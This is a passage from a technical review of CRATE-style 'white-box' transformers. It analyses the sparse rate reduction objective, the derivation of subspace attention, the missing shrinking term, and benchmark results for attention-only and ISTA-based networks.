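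This doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues, who showed only that some weights avoid collapse. Reaching the final state may also take far more layers than a real network has. Rigollet describes long periods in which the tokens sit in several clusters before the clusters merge, and the kind of normalisation affects how fast this happens. A network could end during such a period, with its clusters well separated. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski and colleagues plotted the similarity between tokens in a trained ALBERT model, which reuses the same weights at every layer. More pairs of tokens became nearly identical with depth.

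Clustering at points compresses tokens much more than the account requires. If 1,000 tokens in five groups collapse to five points, only five distinct vectors remain, and no later layer can distinguish the members of a group. If the tokens converge to five 64-dimensional subspaces, each token keeps its own 64 coordinates. The hyperplanes of Geshkovski and colleagues preserve more than that, since each one has 1,023 dimensions in a 1,024-dimensional space. But they are parallel, whereas the account requires low-dimensional, nearly perpendicular subspaces through the origin.

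The SNR can't distinguish these outcomes, because a cluster that has shrunk to a point inside its subspace has no noise left and therefore a perfect SNR. An experiment would also have to measure how much the tokens in a group still differ within the subspace, since these differences grow along with the signal under Theorem 1 but shrink under repeated averaging.

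## Compression measured by coding rate, and whether it falls

The coding rate measures how widely a set of vectors is spread, so it responds to differences within a subspace that do not affect the SNR. Yu and colleagues derived CRATE's attention step from the coding rate, intending each step to compress the tokens by lowering their rate within the subspaces. The step CRATE takes raises this rate in simple cases, but it can still denoise the tokens because the rate and the SNR measure different things.

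### Coding rate and sparse rate reduction

Suppose someone wants to store $N$ token representations of $d$ dimensions and accepts an average squared error of $\epsilon^2$ per token. If the tokens came from a Gaussian centred on the origin, each would take about

$$R(Z) \;=\; \frac{1}{2} \log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\, Z Z^\top\right) \;=\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(1 + \frac{d\, v_i}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

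units of storage. The columns of $Z$ are the tokens, and $v_i$ is their mean squared coordinate along the $i$-th principal direction of the set. With natural logarithms, one unit is about 1.44 bits. A direction in which the tokens hardly vary costs almost nothing. In a direction with plenty of variation, doubling the tokens' spread costs one more bit.

A thousand tokens collapsed to a single point span only one direction, so their coding rate is low. Tokens that fill five 64-dimensional subspaces span 320 directions, so their rate is much higher. Yu and colleagues want a high coding rate $R(Z)$ because it keeps the representations diverse.

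They also want a low rate within the subspaces. To compute it, they project every token onto every subspace and add up the rates of the projections:

$$R^c(Z; U) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(U_k^\top Z) \;=\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\det\left(I + \gamma\, (U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2} .$$

The version of rate reduction behind ReduNet needed labels that assign each item to a group. Here, the subspaces take the place of the labels. Sparse rate reduction combines both rates with a count of nonzero entries, $\lVert Z \rVert_0$, weighted by $\lambda$:

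$$\max_Z \;\; R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0 .$$

The objective includes a count of nonzero entries because rotating the tokens and the subspaces together changes neither coding rate. Without the count, subspaces aligned with the coordinate axes, where tokens have many zeros, would score the same as rotated ones.

The two rates are a poor test of whether each token lies near a single subspace. Suppose the subspaces are the two coordinate axes of a plane. The tokens (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) lie exactly on the axes, while the four tokens at (±0.71, ±0.71) are as far from the axes as tokens of that length can be. Both sets have a mean squared coordinate of 0.5 along each axis, and they have the same $R$ and $R^c$. Only the sparsity term differs, because the first set has four nonzero entries and the second has eight.

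Token components orthogonal to all the subspaces also don't affect $R^c$. If the subspaces didn't span the whole space, $R^c$ could fall to zero while $R$ stayed high, because every token could be orthogonal to all of them. The objective is therefore sensible only if the subspaces together span the space.

### From the gradient to attention

CRATE alternates between lowering $R^c$ and improving the other two terms, which leads to its sparsifying step. Writing $Y_k = U_k^\top Z$ for the tokens' coordinates in subspace $k$, the gradient of $R^c$ is

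$$\nabla R^c \;=\; \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k Y_k \left(I + \gamma\, Y_k^\top Y_k\right)^{-1} .$$

Yu and colleagues interpret this as the residual from regressing each token's projection on the other tokens' projections. A gradient step of size $\kappa$ subtracts some of that residual. In a principal direction where the tokens' squared coordinates add up to $s$, the step multiplies every coordinate by $1 - \kappa\gamma/(1 + \gamma s)$, so directions with little variation shrink the most.

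The exact gradient requires a matrix inverse for every subspace, which is expensive. Four changes turn the exact step into CRATE's attention layer:

1. Replace the inverse with the start of its series, $(I + A)^{-1} \approx I - A$, where $A = \gamma Y_k^\top Y_k$. The gradient becomes $\gamma \sum_k U_k Y_k - \gamma^2 \sum_k U_k Y_k Y_k^\top Y_k$.
2. Replace the dot products $Y_k^\top Y_k$ with their softmax, so that each token draws mainly on similar tokens. This turns the sum after the minus sign into MSSA.
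3. Assume that the subspaces fill the space, so that $\sum_k U_k U_k^\top = I$. The step is now
$$Z \;\underbrace{-\; \kappa\gamma\, Z}_{\text{shrinking term}} \;+\; \kappa\gamma^2\, \mathrm{MSSA}(Z) .$$
4. Drop the shrinking term and use $Z + \mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$.

The series is accurate only if the eigenvalues of $A$ are well below one. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that this requires small token vectors, and they rely on layer normalisation to keep them small. They add that the approximation becomes less accurate for longer sequences, because the dot-product matrix grows with the number of tokens while the true gradient does not.

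With $\gamma = 1$, which they describe as the practical choice, and $N$ unit-length tokens spread evenly over 384 dimensions, the average eigenvalue is $N/384$. For 196 tokens it is about 0.5, and the series gives 0.5 where the correct value is 0.67. For 1,024 tokens it is about 2.7, and the series gives −1.7 where the correct value is 0.27. The sign is wrong, and a step that should shrink the tokens lengthens them.

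The softmax stops this growth because its weights always sum to one. But the result is no longer the gradient of $R^c$, and the derivation doesn't provide another objective whose gradient it is.

### The missing shrinking term

*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) argues that dropping the shrinking term reverses the step's effect, so that CRATE's attention decompresses the tokens.

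A single token in one dimension shows this. The token starts at 1, with $\gamma = 1$ and a step size of 0.1. Its squared coordinate is $s = 1$, so its rate is $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+s) = 0.347$ nats, or half a bit. The exact gradient is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. With only one token, attention returns the token itself.

| Update | New position | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.347 |
| Exact gradient step | 0.95 | 0.322 |
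| Attention with the shrinking term | 1 | 0.347 |
| Attention without the shrinking term, as implemented | 1.1 | 0.396 |
| Attention with a minus sign | 0.9 | 0.297 |

The same thing happens for other values of $s$. Cutting off the series replaces the rate $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+a)$, where $a = \gamma s$, with $\frac{1}{2}(a - a^2/2)$, which Hu and colleagues point out is a lower bound on the true rate. The shrinking term comes from $a$ and the attention term from $-a^2/2$. A step that lowers only $-a^2/2$ always increases $a$, so the true rate rises.

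Keeping the shrinking term helps only while $a$ is below 1, where the lower bound peaks. Above 1, a descent step on the bound moves the token outward even with both terms in place. At $a = 2$, for example, the true gradient is 0.4 and the approximate gradient is −6, so the exact step moves the token to 1.96 while the approximate step moves it to 2.6.

In a larger test, Hu and colleagues drew 196 tokens from a Gaussian in 384 dimensions and passed them through 12 attention layers, each with six random subspaces. They measured $R^c$ before and after each layer, using that layer's own bases both times, and found that every layer raised it.

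They then compared five versions of the update. Exact gradient descent lowered $R^c$ across the layers. Attention without the shrinking term raised it, with or without the softmax. The cut-off series with the shrinking term but no softmax also raised it, so dropping the shrinking term is only part of the problem.

None of the five versions combined the softmax with the shrinking term, as the step that Yu and colleagues originally derived did before they simplified it. With $\gamma = 1$ and a step size of at most 1, the original step replaces each token's projection with a weighted average of the old projections, so the longest projection in a subspace can't get longer. $R^c$ can still rise if attention pulls short projections toward long ones, but the original step limits how far it can rise, and the implemented step doesn't.

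### Later versions of the derivation

In their longer paper from 2024, Yu and colleagues repeat the derivation and again leave the shrinking term out of the layer. They also prove that, if the noise is very small and the numbers of tokens and dimensions are typical of real transformers, a step against the exact gradient of $R^c$ moves a token toward its nearest subspace. This links compression with denoising, but only for the exact gradient, which CRATE doesn't compute.

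The longer paper also introduces a decoder, a network that turns representations back into data. The decoder is meant to undo the compression, so its layers subtract MSSA to raise $R^c$. But Hu and colleagues subtract MSSA to lower $R^c$, and in the one-token example subtraction does lower it.

The 2026 textbook by Buchanan and colleagues also includes the shrinking term in the derivation but drops it without comment when defining the layer. Its formulas for a version of CRATE that processes text from left to right do keep the term.

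The same book avoids this objection when it derives the attention step of ToST, the network that weights subspaces separately for each token. The derivation replaces each group's log-determinant with a sum of logarithms, one for each basis direction. This sum is an upper bound on the log-determinant as long as the basis covers the group's subspace. ToST then follows the exact gradient of the sum, with the minus sign intact. Lowering this upper bound limits the true rate, a guarantee CRATE lacks because it lowers a lower bound.

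### Why a rising rate is compatible with a rising SNR

As the derivation of MSSA showed, dropping the shrinking term makes the tokens longer. With a suitable step size, their direction doesn't change, so their SNR doesn't either. The coding rate, however, depends on length, so it rises if every token gets longer and nothing else changes.

Under Definition 1, the difference can be calculated for a large number of tokens in five perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions, with $\delta = 0.2$ and an SNR of 2.5. Along each of the 320 directions, a fifth of the tokens have signal with variance 1 and the rest have noise with variance 0.04, so the mean squared coordinate is 0.232. If the precision is set so that $p/\epsilon^2 = 1$, each direction contributes $\frac{1}{2}\log 1.232 = 0.104$ to $R^c$.

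The table compares single steps of similar size. The amplified signal follows Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1, with $\eta\tau = 0.3$.

| Update | $R^c$ per direction | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 2.5 |
| Exact gradient step with $\kappa\gamma = 0.3$ | 0.062 | 2.5 |
| Signal multiplied by 1.3, as in Theorem 1 | 0.157 | 3.25 |
| The same, with tokens rescaled to their original length | 0.104 | 3.25 |
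| Signal multiplied by 0.7, from subtracting attention | 0.061 | 1.75 |

The denoising step in Theorem 1 raises $R^c$, as Hu and colleagues object, but it also raises the SNR. Rescaling the tokens then returns $R^c$ to exactly its original value, although the tokens are now cleaner. In this setting, $R^c$ provides no information about the SNR beyond what the tokens' length provides. Subtracting attention compresses the tokens about as much as the exact gradient step does, but makes them noisier.

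The exact gradient leaves the SNR unchanged here because every direction has the same total variation, so signal and noise shrink by the same factor. The number of tokens explains the apparent contradiction with the theorem in Yu and colleagues' longer paper. If 196 tokens are divided among six subspaces of 64 dimensions, each subspace has about 33 tokens. Their signals span at most 33 directions, and the other 31 contain only noise from other groups. The exact gradient shrinks those directions most, so it removes about half of the squared noise while barely shrinking a strong signal. With thousands of tokens, the signals would span every direction and this advantage would disappear.

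Whether $R^c$ falls or rises is therefore only weak evidence for or against denoising. The objection is more serious for the claim that CRATE's attention performs gradient descent on a compression objective. That claim is the main reason for calling the network interpretable.

### What happens if the sign is flipped

Hu and colleagues trained several versions of a small CRATE model (12 layers, width 384) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image classification datasets with 10 and 100 classes. The versions differ in the matrix they apply to the output of the attention heads. CRATE-C uses the derived bases, CRATE-N negates them, CRATE-T transposes the matrix that contains them, and the standard CRATE learns a separate matrix.

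| Output of the attention heads | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived bases (CRATE-C) | 3.94 million | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Fixed random matrix | 3.94 million | 80.7% | not reported |
| Derived bases with a minus sign (CRATE-N) | 3.94 million | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Identity matrix | 3.94 million | 83.2% | not reported |
| Transposed bases (CRATE-T) | 3.94 million | 85.5% | 60.6% |
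| Separately learned matrix (CRATE) | 5.71 million | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Flipping the sign improved accuracy by almost 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost 12 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that following the compression objective more closely helps the network generalise.

The other rows make this hard to believe. A fixed random matrix improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 nearly as much as the minus sign did, and the identity matrix improved it more. Neither matrix is derived from the objective. Transposing the bases sends each head's output in directions with no particular relation to the head's subspace, yet it came within about 2 points of the standard CRATE on both tests. The derived bases seem to be such a bad choice of output matrix that almost any replacement is an improvement. Hu and colleagues themselves list the gap between CRATE-N and CRATE-T as a limitation.

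The result also fits poorly with the denoising account. CRATE-C, the version whose attention step matches the one in Theorem 1 apart from the threshold, performed worst. If its plus sign denoises the tokens and a minus sign makes them noisier, one would expect the opposite ranking. The comparison doesn't refute the account, because the sparsifying step, normalisation and learned bases could all change what the signs do in a trained network. But it doesn't support the idea that attention helps these networks by moving tokens toward the subspaces of its heads.

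### Measurements inside trained CRATE models

The toy experiment uses random subspaces and leaves out the sparsifying step, so trained models could behave differently. In CRATE models trained on ImageNet, Yu and colleagues measured $R^c$ right after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each sparsifying step, averaging over 1,000 images. Both fell from layer to layer in most cases. The share of nonzero entries rose at the last layer, which they attribute to the classifier that reads the final representation.

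The pattern was similar across model sizes, and deeper models tended to lower both quantities further. Untrained models did not lower them effectively, and training improved both curves.

Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse effect of training. They trained CRATE, CRATE-C, CRATE-N and CRATE-T on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tracked the full objective with its sign reversed,

$$\lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0 + R^c(Z; U) - R(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

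so that lower values are better. At random initialisation, it fell almost steadily through the first nine layers and then rose. As training continued, it rose at every layer in all four versions, except for a few of the last layers of CRATE-C. The networks thus got worse at the objective while they learned to classify images. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and loses useful information, and that training partly undoes this.

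The two sets of curves measure different quantities, so both can be correct. Yu and colleagues plot compression and sparsity separately and leave out $R(Z)$. A network that shrinks all its tokens lowers both $R^c$ and $R(Z)$, so the objective may not improve. Hu and colleagues include $R(Z)$ but report only the sum, so their curves don't show how each term changes. The datasets, model sizes and measurement points also differ.

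The sum may mostly reflect sparsity. For 196 tokens at a width of 384, the term $\lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0$ can reach about 7,500 if it counts entries as the formula states. With the scale in their models, the coding rate $R(Z)$ is at most about 190 for 196 tokens of length one and about 760 for tokens 20 times as long. The curves could therefore rise because training makes the tokens less sparse, regardless of how $R^c$ changes. That would conflict with the sparsity curves of Yu and colleagues, which come from other data, and the rise would not show how training affects compression.

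A falling $R^c$ curve is also hard to attribute to attention, because the sparsifying step between attention steps tends to shorten the tokens, which lowers $R^c$ by itself. Hu and colleagues suspect that this step explains why the full objective improves over the first nine layers of an untrained network even though attention alone raises $R^c$. Their models apply layer normalisation before both steps, which also keeps the length that attention adds from building up over many layers.

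Each layer has its own bases, so $R^c$ can also fall from one layer to the next because the subspaces change or the basis columns get shorter, even if the tokens stay the same. The toy experiment avoids this by using the same bases to measure the tokens before and after each step. The same measurement in a trained model, with basis columns of length one and tokens rescaled to a common length, would show whether attention compresses the tokens.

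### Sparse rate reduction and generalisation

Even if training makes the objective worse within a network, the objective might still predict which finished networks generalise well. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, using the four versions of CRATE and two settings each for batch size, learning rate, dropout and width. They stopped training each model at the same low training loss. For each model, they then measured the gap between validation and training loss, and averaged the sign-reversed objective over all layers.

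They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the models with a lower value always have the smaller gap, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is reversed. They calculated it separately for the 32 models at each width. At width 384, $\tau$ was 0.445, which means the objective ordered about 72% of the pairs correctly. At width 768, it was 0.407.

Both values were the highest among more than 20 measures, but not by much. A measure based on how confidently a model separates the classes reached 0.415 at width 384, and one based on the flatness of the loss around the trained weights reached 0.337 at width 768. Much of the correlation at width 384 comes from differences between the four versions of CRATE, where $\tau$ was 0.714. When only the batch size changed, $\tau$ was −0.067. The objective may therefore be useful mainly for identifying which of the four designs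 is better, and four is a small number to generalise from.

Hu and colleagues describe a high $\tau$ as evidence of a causal relationship, but a correlation can't establish one. They also ran a more direct test, adding the objective's value at the last layer to the training loss as a penalty to see whether accuracy changed. CRATE-C improved from 76.9% to 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.4% to 44.5% on CIFAR-100. The standard CRATE improved by 0.12 points on each, which could easily be chance, since they report no variation between runs. When they penalised a randomly chosen layer at each training step, all four versions got worse on CIFAR-10, and CRATE fell from 86.7% to 85.4%.

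These results also don't directly extend to ordinary transformers. As Hu and colleagues note, computing $R^c$ requires one basis per head, but an ordinary head has separate query, key and value matrices, so it isn't clear which should define the subspace.

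## Networks built on the principle, with and without feed-forward layers

CRATE and the attention-only transformer (AoT) use the same kind of attention step, but CRATE follows it with a sparse-coding step in place of a standard transformer's feed-forward layer, while the AoT has attention alone. Wang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that feed-forward layers add only marginal gains. Their results support this for ordinary attention in small language models, but much less for the subspace attention that the denoising account is about.

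### The sparse-coding step

In sparse rate reduction, attention lowers the rate within the subspaces. The second step has to produce few nonzero entries while keeping the overall coding rate $R(Z)$ high. Yu and colleagues do this with a dictionary $D$, a learned $d \times d$ matrix whose columns serve as patterns. For each token $z$, the step looks for a vector $z'$ with few nonzero entries such that $Dz'$ is close to $z$. If the columns of $D$ are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying by $D$ only rotates the tokens, so $R(Z)$ stays about the same. The step therefore tries to preserve the overall rate but does not actively raise it.

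ISTA solves this problem by repetition, and CRATE runs one round of it per layer:

$$z' \;=\; \operatorname{ReLU}\left(z + \eta\, D^\top (z - Dz) - \eta\lambda \mathbf{1}\right) .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on nonzero entries, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The old token is the first guess for its own coefficients, and $z - Dz$ is the error of that guess.

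The earlier example had a dot at (5, 2.5) near a line with direction (0.8, 0.6). If the dictionary's columns are that direction and the perpendicular one, (−0.6, 0.8), then with $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ the step computes the dot's coordinates along the two columns, 5.5 and −1. It subtracts 0.5 from each and sets the negative result to zero, which gives (5, 0) and removes all the noise. The opposite dot, at (−5, −2.5), is just as close to the line, but the step turns its coordinates of −5.5 and 1 into (0, 0.5), which removes the signal and leaves half of the noise.

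A smaller step size makes this less drastic, but the output still never has negative entries. Definition 1 treats a token and its opposite as equally likely, so it fits this step badly. To represent both, a dictionary would need one column for each direction and another for its opposite, and a $d \times d$ dictionary has too few columns. Yu and colleagues nevertheless found that requiring non-negative coefficients helped in their experiments.

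The ISTA step also resembles a feed-forward layer only fairly loosely. Everything inside the ReLU except the constant is linear in $z$, so the multiplications by $D$ and $D^\top$ combine into a single matrix, $I + \eta D^\top - \eta D^\top D$. A standard feed-forward layer computes $z + W_2\, \sigma(W_1^\top z)$, where the nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied between the two matrices, to a hidden vector typically four times as long as the token. The feed-forward layer has about $8d^2$ parameters, while the ISTA step has $d^2$.

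### The attention-only transformer on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues trained two attention-only image models. One uses multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA), and the other uses ordinary attention with separate query, key and value matrices.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AoT with MSSA | 22 million | 71.7% |
| CRATE | 39 million | 79.5% |
| AoT with ordinary attention | 15 million | 69.5% |
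| ViT (standard vision transformer) | 22 million | 72.4% |

The paper describes the attention-only models as slightly worse, with nearly half the parameters. That description is reasonable for the second pair, where the error rate rises by about a tenth, but in the first pair it rises from 20.5% to 28.3%, so the AoT makes over a third more mistakes than CRATE.

The two AoT rows can't be compared because the models were trained differently. Wang and colleagues trained the MSSA model for 90 epochs on ImageNet-21K, a much larger image collection than ImageNet, and then for 50 epochs on ImageNet. They trained the model with ordinary attention only on ImageNet, for 150 epochs.

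Patch size also complicates the comparison with CRATE. The 79.5% model divided images into small patches of 8 pixels, which usually raises accuracy, so part of the gap could come from the patches if the AoT used larger ones. Much of CRATE's extra size may also be an output layer that the final classifier doesn't use. CRATE-Base has 22.8 million parameters with an output layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At a width of 768, an output layer for the roughly 21,800 classes of ImageNet-21K would add about 16 million, bringing the total to 39 million.

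### Restoring a nonlinearity without restoring the parameters

*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* compares AoT and CRATE under the same training procedure. LeJEPA trains a network without labels. One part of the loss pushes the network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image, and another keeps the outputs for different images spread out in all directions. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its output.

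They also built a new attention-only network, AoT-ADMM. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is a way to handle two competing goals by giving each its own copy of the variable. In this network, $Z$ is the copy that attention compresses, $V$ is the sparse copy, and $W$ keeps a running total of their disagreement. Each layer computes

$$\begin{aligned} Z &\leftarrow (1 - a - b)\, Z + a\, \mathrm{MSSA}(Z) + b\,(V - W), \\ V &\leftarrow \operatorname{ReLU}(Z + W - \theta), \\ W &\leftarrow W + Z - V, \end{aligned}$$

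where training adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$, and $\theta$ is a threshold. The network has a ReLU but no dictionary and no feed-forward matrices, so it is almost exactly the same size as an AoT.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 5.4 million | 85.6% | 57.5% |
| AoT-Base | 14.4 million | 84.2% | 57.5% |
| AoT-ADMM-Base | 14.4 million | 88.9% | 63.5% |
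| CRATE-Base | 21.4 million | 89.2% | 63.6% |

AoT-Base has more than twice as many parameters as CRATE-Tiny and does no better, so size alone can't explain its deficit. AoT-ADMM closes nearly the whole gap to CRATE-Base without adding any matrices. Its ReLU may explain the gain, by supplying the nonlinear function on each separate token that AoT lacks. But AoT-ADMM also carries two extra vectors per token from layer to layer and keeps a shrinking term in its update like the one CRATE drops, and no experiment separates the effects of these changes. The images are also tiny, with only 16 patches each.

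If the explanation is right, it partly supports and partly weakens the claim about feed-forward layers. Most of their parameters may be unnecessary for a task like this, but the feed-forward step still matters, since a network without any substitute for it loses 5 to 6 percentage points.

The same paper replaced every feed-forward layer in standard vision transformers with a plain ReLU, which removed about two thirds of the parameters. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.4% in the smaller model and rose from 93.6% to 93.7% in the larger one. However, the reduced models started from pretrained weights and trained partly on the outputs of a pretrained transformer that had learned with feed-forward layers. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, which leaves little room for a larger loss to show up.

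The paper argues on theoretical grounds that LeJEPA's second loss term can replace $R(Z)$. It proves that, for a fixed total variance, both favour equal spread in every direction. But in CRATE, $R(Z)$ applies to the tokens of a single image at every layer, while the loss term applies only to the network's final outputs for a whole batch of images. The paper acknowledges that the two need not involve the same vectors. LeJEPA can prevent the outputs for different images from collapsing, but this doesn't guarantee that the patches within one image stay distinct.

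### Language models with equal parameter counts

Wang and colleagues also trained attention-only language models and a GPT-2 Base model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The paper's text describes the attention-only model with ordinary attention as identical to GPT-2 Base except for the missing feed-forward layers, but its configuration table shows other differences.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Heads per layer |
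|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoT with MSSA, Base | 102 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| AoT with MSSA, Medium | 182 million | 36 | 1,280 | 20 |
| AoT with ordinary attention | 122 million | 24 | 896 | 14 |
| GPT-2 Base | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 12 |

The AoT with ordinary attention has about as many parameters as GPT-2 Base, but twice as many attention layers and 336 heads in total, compared with 144. Deleting the feed-forward layers from GPT-2 Base would leave about 67 million parameters. The experiment therefore tests whether extra attention layers can replace feed-forward layers at the same parameter count, but it doesn't measure how much the feed-forward layers contribute within GPT-2.

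The researchers then tested the models without further training. The models had to predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA and choose a missing word from ten options in the Children's Book Test (CBT). The researchers also measured prediction loss, where lower is better, on the text collections WikiText and PTB.

| Model | WikiText loss | PTB loss | LAMBADA loss | LAMBADA accuracy | CBT nouns | CBT names |
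|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoT with MSSA, Base | 4.65 | 6.03 | 4.70 | 25% | 80% | 74% |
| AoT with MSSA, Medium | 4.22 | 5.08 | 4.47 | 29% | 84% | 77% |
| AoT with ordinary attention | 4.19 | 5.52 | 4.42 | 38% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-2 Base | 4.13 | 5.75 | 4.32 | 40% | 87% | 84% |

Wang and colleagues write that adding feed-forward layers does not improve these results, though it can speed up training. But GPT-2 is ahead of the AoT with ordinary attention on five of the six measures. On WikiText, its loss is lower by 0.06, so the AoT's perplexity (roughly, the number of words it is choosing between) is about 6% higher. The differences seem marginal at this model size and on these tests.

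The tests favour attention, though. In both LAMBADA and the Children's Book Test, the answer often appears earlier in the passage, and attention is good at retrieving it. None of the tests requires a model to recall facts from training. If feed-forward layers matter mainly for such facts, this comparison would miss most of their contribution.

The models with MSSA do much worse. The Base version's WikiText perplexity is 68% higher than GPT-2's, and the Medium version gets only 29% on LAMBADA despite having almost 50% more parameters than GPT-2. The best evidence that a language model can do without feed-forward layers therefore comes from models with ordinary attention rather than MSSA, the operator that Wang and colleagues derived as a denoiser.

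Even the MSSA models probably depart from the derived operator, which needs only one matrix per layer to hold all the subspace bases. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes up about 51 million parameters at a width of 1,024. In the Base model, that leaves about 2.1 million for each of the 24 layers, the size of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The Medium model's size also fits two matrices per layer. The second is most likely a separate output matrix like the one in CRATE.

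### In-context regression

A third set of experiments tested whether attention-only models can learn from examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained random 20-dimensional inputs $x_i$ with the values $w \cdot x_i$ of a linear function, and the model had to predict the value for a new input. The vector $w$ was different in every prompt. In a second version of the task, only three of its entries were nonzero. Wang and colleagues trained each model for 50,000 steps and tested it on 1,280 new prompts. The attention-only models performed nearly as well as a GPT-2-style transformer on both versions.

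The attention-only models had 32 layers and the transformer had 16, all with a width of 128. Their listed sizes are 7.5 million parameters with MSSA, 8.55 million with ordinary attention and 9.63 million for the transformer. These totals seem to include GPT-2's vocabulary table, which has about 6.4 million parameters at this width and isn't needed for a regression task. If so, the layers themselves have only about 1, 2 and 3 million parameters respectively, and the attention-only models did well with considerably fewer parameters than listed.

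This is good evidence that attention and skip connections can carry out a nontrivial computation. Because $w$ changes with every prompt, feed-forward layers have little to memorise. The result is less relevant to subspace denoising, since the inputs are spread evenly over all 20 dimensions and do not lie near a set of smaller subspaces.

### Scaling up CRATE

Scaling the original CRATE from 22.8 to 77.6 million parameters raised its ImageNet accuracy only from 70.8% to 71.3%. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) suspected that the ISTA step was the bottleneck and changed that step in three ways to build CRATE-α.

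The first change widens the dictionary to several times as many columns as the token has entries. The layer starts from coefficients of zero, takes two ISTA steps to find a sparse vector $A$, and returns $DA$. The second change uses a separately learned dictionary $\widehat{D}$ for the output, so the layer returns $\widehat{D}A$ instead. The third adds a skip connection around the whole step.

Yang and colleagues tested the changes on models with 32-pixel patches, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The original CRATE reached 68.5% accuracy. The wider dictionary added 5.3 percentage points, and the separate output dictionary added another 2.0. Adding the skip connection brought the total gain to about 8 points. A model with 8-pixel patches reached 83.2%, compared with 79.5% for the best earlier CRATE, and a larger version reached 85.1%.

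Each change also brings the step closer to a standard feed-forward layer. If the layer took one ISTA step from zero instead of two, its output with the skip connection would be

$$z + \widehat{D}\, \operatorname{ReLU}(\eta D^\top z - \eta\lambda \mathbf{1}) ,$$

which is a feed-forward layer with a ReLU and a fixed negative bias. Yang and colleagues say that the changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. The connection to the original objective does get weaker, though. In CRATE the tokens themselves become sparse, as the objective requires. In CRATE-α only the hidden coefficients $A$ are sparse, and the tokens need not be. And once $\widehat{D}$ differs from $D$, the output is no longer an approximate reconstruction of the input.

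A better replacement for the feed-forward layer raised accuracy by 8 points while the attention step stayed the same, which counts against the view that feed-forward layers are marginal. Part of the gain may come from having more parameters. But tripling CRATE's size had raised its accuracy by only half a point, so where the parameters go seems to matter a lot.

### Attention maps and segmentation

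The designers of these networks want good accuracy, but they also hope that the parts will be easier to understand. The usual evidence is a map of how much attention a special token, which collects information about the whole image, gives to each patch. Even when CRATE models are trained only to classify images, these maps tend to trace the outlines of objects, which gives a rough segmentation. Yang and colleagues report that larger CRATE-α models give better segmentations.

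Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in the AoT, where different heads in the second-to-last layer attended to different parts of objects. They hand-picked the five heads they show, so we can't judge from the pictures how common such heads are.

Wen, Huang and Li (2025), in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*, compared attention maps from different depths. Their network attends to meaningful regions in its early layers, but this pattern fades in later layers. A hybrid with MSSA in the first half and their attention in the second half shows the pattern from the first layer, and it gets stronger with depth.

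MSSA naturally produces these maps because each head gives high scores to patches with similar coordinates, and patches of the same object often look alike. A head would group these patches even if its output removed no noise, so the maps are evidence of grouping but only weak evidence of denoising.

Wen and colleagues also tested segmentation directly by training a decoder to label every pixel. The decoder used only their attention layers, without feed-forward layers, and sat on top of a standard vision transformer. Its overlap with the correct regions was 1.5 percentage points higher than that of a decoder with ordinary attention, and it used a fifth of the computation. Adding random noise to the attention weights made the ordinary decoder's accuracy collapse but had much less effect on theirs. They attribute this to the subspaces, since a small change to a basis hardly changes the subspace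 it spans. The encoder still had its feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't show that a whole network can do without them.

### Cheaper attention from the same objective

Several successors to CRATE keep the compression objective but are designed to use less computation for attention. Ordinary attention and MSSA compare every token with every other, so 1,024 tokens require about a million comparisons per head, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples the work.

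The Token Statistics Transformer (ToST) by Wu and colleagues never compares two tokens directly. Each head uses only how much its group of tokens varies along each basis direction, so doubling the number of tokens only doubles the computation. Wu and colleagues report results competitive with standard transformers on images, language and long sequences, and suggest that comparing pairs of tokens may be less essential than most researchers assume.

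Contract-and-broadcast self-attention, by Wen and colleagues, is a compromise between MSSA and ToST's attention. Each head first summarises the tokens with a small number of representatives, which start as averages over parts of the input and are refined with attention. It then contracts the representatives by applying MSSA to them alone, and broadcasts the resulting changes to all the tokens. The method reduces to MSSA if every token is its own representative, and essentially to ToST's attention if the representatives lie along fixed basis directions.

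Wen and colleagues compared these kinds of attention in networks that were otherwise the same, with ISTA steps in place of feed-forward layers.

| Attention | ImageNet, tiny model | ImageNet, small model |
|---|---|---|
| MSSA | 64.7% | 72.1% |
| Contract-and-broadcast, without the contraction | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Contract-and-broadcast | 63.2% | 71.4% |
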